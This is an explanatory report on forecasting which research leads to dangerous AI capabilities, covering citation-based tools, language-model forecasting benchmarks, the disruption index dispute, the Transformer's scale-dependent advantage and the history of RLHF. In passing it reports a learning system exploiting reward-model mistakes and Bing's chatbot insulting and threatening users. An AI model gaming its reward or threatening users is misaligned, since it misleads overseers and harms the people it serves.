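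Times Higher Education reports that picking papers by their citations after two years would produce about 40% false positives, and that DELPHI halves that. If these are shares of the flagged papers, DELPHI's precision is about 80%, or sixteen times the base rate of 5%. This is much better than the forecasts for whole clusters, but the task is also easier, because the citations a paper received in its first two years, before the forecast, still count towards its centrality after five.

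Weis and Jacobson also trained a version on data up to 2017 and used it to rank papers from 2018, based on how those papers fared by 2019. About two-thirds of the papers on their published list already had at least 100 citations by then, and one had 1,040. Specialists would have known most of them. A funder would probably get more use from DELPHI's ability to find "hidden gems", papers that a citation threshold would miss. MIT News reports that it finds 60% of them.

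The 2018 list also shows that a central paper doesn't have to enable any technology. The list includes a comparison of health care spending in rich countries and a set of worldwide mortality statistics. It also includes a neural network system for planning how to synthesise chemicals, which could in principle help someone make a medicine or a poison. DELPHI's score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of paper.

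*Algorithms predict the success of publications*, an article in the Swiss magazine Horizons, recounts several researchers' criticisms of DELPHI on Twitter. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that a target based mostly on citations rewards science for referring to itself. Andreas Bender expected the model to carry existing academic biases into the future. Anders Sandberg of Oxford quoted the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They had in mind researchers chasing high scores to win grants. If a funder used the score to restrict research, researchers would have a reason to seek low scores instead, and they could avoid attention by publishing outside the 42 journals or not at all.

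### Pairs of ideas that nobody has studied together

DELPHI can score only papers that already exist. In the 2021 Science4Cast competition, entrants tried to forecast AI research that no one had written yet. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the task and compares ten methods.

The organisers extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of about 143,000 AI papers. They linked two concepts if at least one paper mentioned both in its title or abstract, which produced about 18 million links. Entrants saw the network as it stood at the end of 2017 and had to rank pairs of unlinked concepts by how likely each pair was to be linked by the end of 2020.

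These links are much weaker than dependencies. They have no direction, and an abstract links two methods whether the paper combines them or reports that one beats the other. Software picked the concepts by statistical analysis of the text, so generic phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result" are among the most connected nodes. It kept only phrases of two or more words, which excluded "Transformer" on its own.

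The best method combined decision trees with a neural network designed for graphs. It relied on measures that people had chosen by hand, such as how many neighbours each concept had, how many the two concepts shared, and how these numbers had changed over time. Methods that had to find their own patterns in the network did worse. One very crude rule did surprisingly well:

score for a pair = (neighbours of the first concept) + (neighbours of the second concept)

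The rule never ranked first, but it beat some of the machine learning methods. Much of the predictability of new links therefore comes from popular concepts continuing to gain them. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that the most likely new pairs of concepts may not be surprising, and a funder looking for neglected risks would mostly want the surprising ones.

### Why the scores are so high

Krenn and his co-authors scored each method by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random pair of concepts that became linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and over 0.995 for pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

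Such scores are easier to reach when most pairs never link, because many of those pairs are easy to rule out. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pairs will link and 980 won't, and that 784 of the 980 include an obscure phrase that hardly anyone uses. A rule puts those 784 at the bottom and shuffles the other 216 at random. Each pair that will link then ranks above all 784 obscure pairs and, on average, half of the other 196 that won't link:

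AUC = (784 + 98) ÷ 980 = 0.90

The rule scores 0.90 even though it cannot distinguish between plausible pairs. A funder who investigated all 216 would find that only 20 (about 9%) later linked.

Real links can be rarer than that. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) examined about 94 million pairs in which both concepts already had at least ten neighbours in 2011. Only 523,721 of these pairs, about 0.6%, linked for the first time in the next three years. Valente's entry, built on two laptops, scored 0.8925, barely ahead of the organisers' tutorial model at 0.8798.

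That tutorial model also shows the risk of relying on a single backtest. Trained on data from 2009 to 2011, it scored about 0.79 for links made by 2014, 0.72 for 2017 and 0.88 for 2020. Valente could not explain why it did best on the most distant period.

### Which new pairs people will cite

Science4Cast doesn't distinguish between a newly linked pair of concepts that researchers ignore and one that starts a field. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes Impact4Cast, a later system that also predicts how many citations a new pair will receive. Its network is built from 21 million papers, but the nodes are 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, so the results don't directly show how well the method would work on AI.

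Gu and Krenn trained a neural network to predict which pairs of concepts that nobody had linked by 2016 would pass a given number of citations by 2019. They counted a pair's citations as the total for all papers that mention both concepts in their title or abstract. The network used 141 features of each pair, 41 describing its position among the other concepts and 100 describing past citations. They then applied it, without retraining, to 10 million pairs still unlinked in 2019 and checked the results in 2022.

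This backtest relies less on hindsight than ETO's test of its 2026 model did. Some hindsight remains, because Gu and Krenn drew up the list of concepts from papers available up to February 2023. A phrase had to appear in at least six or nine papers, depending on its length, so the list favours ideas that had caught on by then.

For predicting which pairs of concepts would gain at least 100 citations, the AUC was 0.948. A single feature, the share of neighbours that two concepts have in common, reached 0.888 alone. Gu and Krenn then ran a harder test using only pairs that did link within three years, in which the network had to separate those with at most five citations from those with at least 100. The AUC fell to about 0.67, even though this test left out the pairs in between, which should be the hardest to classify. The high score therefore came mostly from predicting whether a pair would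 link at all, and much less from predicting how much it would be cited.

The published figures also imply that the network's precision is at most 2.4% at one setting. The average pair in the 2019–2022 test gained 0.029 citations, so at most 0.29% of pairs can have gained ten or more, or the average would have been higher. At that setting, the network finds 83% of these pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For a million pairs, that means at most about 2,400 correct warnings and almost 100,000 false ones.

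A funder could read only the top of the ranking, where results were much better. The highest-ranked pairs gained, on average, over 1,000 times as many citations as a typical pair. But when Gu and Krenn ranked all the pairs still unlinked in January 2023, the top one was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet. Its rank may come largely from how the network counts links, since an abstract about a new material could mention both as possible applications without connecting them scientifically.

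### Asking language models what will happen next

Language models can read the papers themselves instead of counting links between phrases. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a benchmark of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, of which 1,141 are in AI. The main results cover events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

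The questions cover whether an advance will happen, which of four approaches will achieve it, when it will become public, and how the model itself would solve the problem. In one example, researchers reported in December 2025 that certain compounds made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by then, picked the wrong approach from the list, and gave November 2029 as the date.

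| Model | Correct approach (guessing: 25%) | Will it happen? (guessing: 50%) | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late |

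All six models picked the right approach far more often than chance, but none did much better than a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen. The first task is easier partly because the question identifies which problem matters and the options include the right answer. When the models had to propose their own solutions, GPT-5.4's came closest to what researchers did, but scored only 3.3 out of 10. A funder has neither a list of options nor a guarantee that any approach will work.

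The yes-or-no scores depend on more than foresight. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on events from before its cutoff, which its training data could have covered. Many of the questions concern very narrow findings, and the false versions differ from the true ones only in detail. A model might do badly on these and still be useful for broader questions, such as whether AI agents will soon be able to find software flaws unaided.

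The late dates also result partly from how CUSP selects advances, since it includes only those that had happened by March 2026. If a model reasonably forecasts that ten advances will arrive at various times between 2025 and 2030, the benchmark will include only the few that came early, and the model's dates for those will look too late. Project Hindsight had a similar problem, because it studied only research that somebody had used.

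Wu and colleagues tested whether the models merely lacked information by letting them search the web for material from before the cutoff. This helped, but GPT-5.4's score on dates rose by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by another 0.44 when the model could also read later material. Given the same evidence about AI advances, people answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, though some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o is also an old model, and none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

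Language models may also be poor at anticipating unusual work. In *PreScience*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, models simulated 12 months of AI research by predicting who would collaborate, what they would build on and what they would contribute. The simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. Such a simulation would tend to leave out an enabling advance that surprises specialists.

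### Attention and capability

DELPHI and Impact4Cast predict different citation-based measures, and Science4Cast predicts which phrases will appear together. A capability is what a system can do for a particular user, and it can change without any change in citations or phrase pairings. A company might make its model much better at writing attack code by training it longer on private data, without combining new concepts or publishing a paper. Conversely, a survey of defences against cyberattacks could collect thousands of citations without changing what any attacker can do.

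CUSP comes closer, because some of its AI events are results on capability benchmarks. It also includes forecasts of future results, such as when an AI agent would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, given a best score of 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% the following month, earlier than any of the tested models had predicted. But correctly forecasting when a score will rise wouldn't identify the research responsible.

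Attention can still be a useful filter. Researchers tend to notice methods that work, so an enabling advance is probably more likely than an average paper to become central. The size of this difference is unknown because nobody has a list of enabling advances to compare with DELPHI's rankings. Without that list, a funder can't convert a precision of 80% for central papers into a precision for dangerous ones.

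### Why there are so few examples to learn from

A computer can calculate the centrality of every old paper, which gave DELPHI plenty of examples to learn from. Training a model to recognise research that leads to dangerous capabilities would require someone to label past papers by hand as having enabled a dangerous capability.

To judge whether a paper unlocked a dangerous capability, researchers would first have to specify the capability, the user and a test, and find out when a system first passed. Developers run many such tests privately, so the first public report may come well after the capability itself. Researchers would then have to estimate how much later the capability would have arrived without the paper. Graphs that label how methods build on each other can suggest which papers to examine, but they can't be used on their own to estimate that delay. A developer could sometimes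 retrain a model without the method and see whether the capability disappears. That would be expensive for a large model, and it would show only that this system needed the method, not how soon another group would have found a substitute.

The training data would also need papers labelled as harmless. A method from 2023 that has enabled nothing dangerous so far might enable something dangerous in 2028, so the label would have to cover a fixed period after publication, such as five years. A short period would mislabel slow contributions, as Hindsight's cut-off date did, and a long one would leave out most of modern AI, which is too recent.

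Even a generous list of dangerous capabilities would be short, and its entries wouldn't be independent. If the same few advances in language models made AI more useful for hacking, fraud and biology, those three capabilities would provide little more than one example of how such advances come about. With so few cases, any test would also be weak. If a method flagged all five of five independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still extend down to 48%.

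Kris Willis, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, describes in *Making Our Own Luck* how a team trained a model on only 21 medical breakthroughs, all of which had won major prizes. The model searched for topics with a burst of new, influential papers and produced 18 signals for 1994 to 1997. The team traced 17 of them forward to a breakthrough. The exception was a class of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its maker withdrew over heart risks. However, the team judged success afterwards and counted some advances that had won no major prize. Willis acknowledges that accuracy is hard to estimate from so few cases.

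Drug approval is a much better label, since a regulator decides each case and records the date. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* describes a model that uses publication and citation patterns to identify topics that will lead to approved drugs. It predicted 80% of the target drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval. This is good evidence that these patterns can be used to forecast more concrete outcomes than citations when there is a clear outcome to train on. It doesn't show that any particular paper was necessary for a drug, and dangerous AI capabilities lack an equivalent label because no regulator certifies that a system has become dangerous.

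Researchers could get around the shortage by training forecasting models on milestones in ordinary capabilities, such as the first time a system passes a given score in coding or computer use. There are many more of these milestones, and their dates are public, but someone would still have to work out which research each one depended on. Patterns found in them might carry over to cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. They would carry over less well to biological weapons, where much of what an attacker needs lies outside machine learning.

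## The transformer: when could a citation network have flagged it?

The Transformer would appear on almost any list of enabling advances in machine learning. Its dates are well documented, and researchers have tested several warning methods on it in hindsight. The test is easy, because a real forecaster wouldn't know which advance to look for.

### What the Transformer replaced

Before 2017, most leading language systems used recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. The most popular kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is better than simpler recurrent networks at retaining information from many words back. Each step in a recurrent network depends on the result of the previous one, so a computer can't process all the words at once.

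The best translation systems also used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh how relevant each input word is to the word it is producing. In *Attention is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention and dropped recurrence. In their design, the Transformer, each word can draw directly on the others, so a computer can process a whole sentence at once during training. The Transformer scored 28.4 out of 100 on a standard English-to-German test of how closely a translation matches human ones. It also took much less time to train than its rivals.

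Faster training made it practical to build much larger models and train them on much more text. Most of today's leading language models still use a version of the transformer, although their abilities also depend on training methods that developers added later.

### What a monitor could have seen

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and two colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation system. A citation network from the end of that year would have shown a new, little-cited paper that improved recurrent networks. A forecaster who followed growth would have favored recurrent networks and been right for two years. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) found that the share of recurrent models in language-processing papers peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022. The Transformer's share rose from zero to 47%.

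By 2016 researchers had published several of the Transformer's main parts, including attention and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. A citation network would have included them, along with thousands of other techniques that researchers might have combined.

Even in hindsight, the citations are misleading about which parts mattered. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, point out that the Transformer paper discusses the LSTM and many of its descendants in its introduction. It mentions layer normalization only briefly, as a ready-made component. A network that gave more weight to references discussed at length would therefore rank the LSTM, which the Transformer replaced, above layer normalization, which it used.

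*Attention Is All You Need* appeared online on 12 June 2017, and specialists noticed almost immediately. In the published reviews from NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called it "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to replicate it. The same reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" and credited their combination and the details needed to make it work, some of which were only in the code.

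A funder who phoned a few specialists in late 2017 would have learned about the Transformer sooner than one who relied on any citation tool. But the specialists would probably have described it as a faster and somewhat better way to translate. Another of the paper's three reviewers put the improvement at about one point on the translation scale, and none of them discussed what much larger Transformers might do.

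By 2019 the Transformer's importance was clear. Google had used it to build BERT, and OpenAI had used it to build GPT and GPT-2. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on papers up to 2017 and found that it did much worse on papers from 2019 onwards, because the most useful words for classification had changed from ones like "convolutional" to ones like "bert", "transformer" and "pretrained". A plain citation count would have flagged the Transformer by then, about a year before GPT-3, but specialists would have learned nothing new from it.

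| Way of flagging the Transformer | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| Asking specialists | Second half of 2017 |
| Counting two years of citations | June 2019 |
| Helping to define a Map of Science cluster, under the Map's current rules | March 2020 |
| Five-year disruption index | June 2022 |
| Centrality of Google's patent, three years after grant | October 2022 |

These dates ignore publication lag, which would push most of them later. The last two methods would have missed GPT-3 by about two years.

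### How the disruption index works

The disruption index is a score for whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or together with them. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) traces it to Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who introduced it in 2017 as the CD index. They devised it for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to papers. To calculate it, one takes all the later papers that cite the new work, its references or both, and sorts them into three groups:

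disruption index = (new only − both) ÷ (new only + both + old only)

"New only" is the number of later papers that cite the new work but none of its references. "Old only" is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new work. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the new work together with its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the new work but none of its references.

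Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both the new work and its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. Now suppose one of the references is a classic that another 900 papers cite without citing the new work. The index falls to (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.04, although citations to the new work haven't changed.

The usual version counts papers from the five years after publication. This gives citations time to build up, but nobody could have calculated the score for a June 2017 paper before June 2022.

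Waiting wouldn't have helped much. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues calculated three versions of the index for prominent language-processing papers and found all three close to zero throughout the switch to Transformers. Bahdanau's 2014 attention paper scored 0.10 and BERT scored −0.06. They couldn't score the Transformer paper because OpenAlex, the open database they used, had split its record into pieces.

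Part of the reason may be that papers presenting the Transformer as an improvement on the LSTM often cite both, which the index counts as evidence that the Transformer was not disruptive.

### A signal from abstracts

*Citations Are Late* mainly tests an alternative, reading what researchers write about their methods. The team used a small language model to read the titles and abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. For each paper, the model recorded whether the method relied on recurrent networks, whether the paper challenged them and whether it reported problems with them. The model had to support its judgements with quotes from the abstract. The work cost less than $11, including a second case from computer vision.

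The researchers turned these judgements into quarterly signals and set the alarm rule in advance. A signal had to rise more than two standard deviations above its earlier average and stay there for two quarters in a row.

One signal met the rule in the first quarter of 2016, when the share of papers relying on recurrent networks reached 61%, compared with about 20% in the baseline period. That was five quarters before the Transformer paper and 25 quarters before anyone could have calculated the paper's five-year index. The 20-quarter difference is the index's five-year window, so any method that works from recent text would have the same advantage.

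Even five quarters overstates the warning, because a rise in recurrent networks' popularity set off the alarm. That popularity peaked in early 2016, and a forecaster at the time could reasonably have read the alarm as a sign that recurrent networks had won. Their later decline showed that they were losing ground, but not what would replace them or what the replacement would make possible.

In computer vision, the first alarm came after the breakthrough. Researchers used to design by hand the features that a program looked for in an image, until a deep neural network called AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. The alarm came one quarter later, in the first quarter of 2013. It also came from a different signal, the share of papers challenging the old method, so a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which signal to watch.

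The labels look fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled about 100 of the language-processing abstracts, and the language models' labels matched their reconciled answers on 88% of the relevant papers. Simpler text measures, such as counting words like "attention" and "transformer", never set off an alarm.

It is less clear whether the method would work on a shift that nobody has recognised yet. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues chose both shifts because they were already well documented, and they told the model which old method to look for. When they had software group the papers' assumptions without naming one, reliance on recurrence was only the 11th largest of 16 groups, so a forecaster in 2016 would have had to work out that it was the one to watch.

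The number of false alarms is also unknown. A comparison set of language-processing papers on other topics triggered no alarms, but the comparison set of vision papers eventually did. The team didn't try the method on popular techniques that simply stayed popular, and a rule triggered by rising popularity might well flag many of them. The language model was also trained after the Transformer had succeeded, so hindsight may have affected its judgements despite the quoted evidence.

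### The dispute over the index

The disruption index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the 20th century. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, as The Economist recounted in August 2026.

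One group of critics blames missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because there are no listed references for later papers to cite alongside it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software bug had removed about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score from the original study's charts, though not from its averages. They looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

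These gaps are more common in older records, so average scores fall as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) also urges caution about the patent results because of measurement bias.

Other critics blame the formula. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) reports that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer reference list is more likely to include a classic, which enlarges the "old only" group, as in the example above. Average scores would therefore drift towards zero even if scientists were as inventive as ever.

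In August 2026 *Nature* published Holst's critique under a milder title, which says that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they applied the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a large decline, as big as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. They also objected that a fifth of the works in the critics' data were items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books rather than research. VUB, the critics' university, maintains that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected.

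Park, Leahey and Funk also helped compile *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of the studies used the wording of patents or the features of cars and phones instead of citations, so missing references can't explain their results. The inventory also lists exceptions, including a study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014. Another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades, so a funder who wanted to know whether AI was in a disruptive period would get opposite answers from the two studies.

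The index is a poor way to find individual disruptive papers, whoever is right about the trend. In one open database that Holst and colleagues examined, 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers had a perfect score, and 97% of those had no recorded references. A list of the top-scoring papers would therefore be largely database errors or, if Park and his co-authors are right about the data, obituaries and editorials.

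More careful use of the index doesn't help much either. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether eight versions of the index could pick out prize-winning and other honoured papers from 10.7 million papers. The standard version had an average AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while a plain citation count reached 0.95. For papers linked to the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, the index scored 0.63 and the citation count 0.83.

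Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that honoured papers aren't necessarily disruptive. Citations may also influence prize committees, which would make the citation count look like a better measure than it is. The data run to 2020, so many of the papers had decades to collect citations, and the 0.95 doesn't show that citations would have identified them early.

Fang and Evans offer one explanation for the index's weakness. They found that 74% of the citations that count as disruptive come from work that cites the paper on its own, without its references or the later papers that build on it. Researchers often cite reusable tools, such as software, datasets and layer normalization, in this way. A work can therefore score highly because it is a handy component, without having overturned anything. A widely used component may be just as important for tracing dependencies, but a funder would need to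 know which of the two a high score reflects.

### An advantage that grew with computing power

Better citation measures still couldn't have shown the Transformer's full importance in 2017, because its advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at the scale of that year's models than at today's.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of algorithmic progress, measured by the fall in the computing power needed for a given result. One estimate for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is a factor of 3 a year. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5 to 10. Matching GPT-2's pretraining performance took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

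Such averages make progress look like a steady stream of improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the progress came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, made the model only 7.9 times more efficient.

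They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, on the same web text and with separate tuning for each. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.9 + a × (computing power)^(−b)

The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent b determines how quickly the rest shrinks. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more computing power removes about 19% of the removable error for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

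That small difference compounds. By these curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger:

| Comparison | How much less computing power the Transformer needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times | Experiments |
| At a loss of 4.4 | 29 times | Experiments |
| At 2017 training budgets | About 77 times | Extrapolation |
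| At 2023 training budgets | 352 times | Extrapolation |

This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement, an advance whose benefit grows with the computing power used. The components researchers added to it after 2017 barely changed the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers who followed an influential 2020 recipe were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this gave a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and everything else in the analysis gave 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. Because they multiply, the researchers divided up the credit using logarithms:

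share from the two scale-dependent changes = log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% on its own.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. By a standard rule of thumb, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, and a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 is roughly 60,000 times larger. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to the experimental results at one point, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the 88% figure.

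The comparison could also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The analysis leaves out improvements in training data as well.

### How long the delay would have been

The experiments let Gundlach and colleagues estimate how well language models would have worked without the Transformer, which citation data don't show. One can use their figures to roughly estimate the delay its absence would have caused.

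An LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would perform about as well as a Transformer trained on 1/352 of that budget. Training budgets for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so they were 352 times smaller about four years earlier. Without the Transformer, the language models of 2023 might have been about as good as those of 2019.

The real delay could have been shorter, because the estimate assumes that nobody would have invented another replacement for recurrent networks, and many people were working on the problem. It could also have been longer, because the calculation counts only operations, while Transformers also make better use of parallel hardware, and because companies might have spent less on training if the results had been worse. Losing four years of progress in predicting text also wouldn't necessarily delay any particular dangerous capability by four years.

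The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 needs similar care, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same further refinement. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve after the initial gain when compared with ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who saw the 63% figure might conclude that researchers were making one discovery after another, when developers were only spending more on the same design.

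### Finding the next one before anyone scales it

An advance like the Transformer can look modest in the literature until someone pays to scale it up. A citation network records that a paper built on the Transformer, but not how much computing power the paper used or whether the Transformer's advantage was growing. Two methods that each halve the cost of training a small model would look alike in the network, even if one would cut the cost of training a large model a hundredfold.

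But a researcher can sometimes detect the growth with little computing power. The Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 times within fairly small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type that Nvidia launched in 2017. A laboratory could in principle have run a similar comparison that year, although it would have had to pick the Transformer from many new designs and would have lacked later knowledge about how to scale models fairly. Still, a funder could learn more by paying for tests of promising methods at several sizes than by waiting for citations.

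Such tests wouldn't catch everything. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers with small budgets would probably abandon such a method and might never publish it. A company with enough computing power to try it at large scale could be the first to discover its value, and would have good commercial reasons to keep the result secret.

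## Human feedback and reasoning training: research with both safety and dangerous uses

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. RLHF teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. A later method, reasoning training, rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. It made models much better at mathematics and programming, and probably at cyberattacks. Both methods have led to useful and harmful work, which makes it hard to mark either one as safe or dangerous in a dependency network.

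### How a model learns from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. This works well for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward. It is much harder to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided writing the formula by learning the reward from people. Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

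1. The system acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and supplies the rewards for the first step.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward, r, and turns two totals into a prediction:

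probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is about 73%. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers r₁ relative to r₂.

The method needed at most five hours of human feedback to learn most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula. Collecting feedback throughout training also stopped the system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

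Christiano and colleagues say their approach follows earlier work on learning from rankings, and that their main contribution was scaling it up to modern neural networks.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

For several years, much of the work that built on the paper was also about agents in games and simulations, so a forecaster who followed only this work would have expected it to lead to better robots. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, presents preferences as one of several ways to guide a learning agent. *B-Pref* (2021) uses the paper's preference formula in a benchmark for comparing methods that learn from preferences.

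In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls first trying the method on language models in mid-2017, using LSTMs before the Transformer's release, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first project applying the method to language models in 2019, using Transformers. The method therefore seems to have needed a better language model before it was very useful for text, but citation networks rarely include failed prototypes like this one.

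In 2020 OpenAI researchers used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, introduced in early 2022, extended the method to instructions of all kinds. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less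 than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

Christiano stands by the work. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. He also argues that more ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same techniques.

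Critics object that RLHF made AI more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, guessed in the comments that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

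Two OpenAI models provide a rough test of this. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating good answers, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data, so the comparison isn't clean. A modest average improvement could also hide a large drop in embarrassing answers, which would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

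Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, showed how badly a product could turn out without RLHF. But he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought that Microsoft had done the imitation training poorly.

The two men also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result:

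| Cause | Estimated speed-up | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
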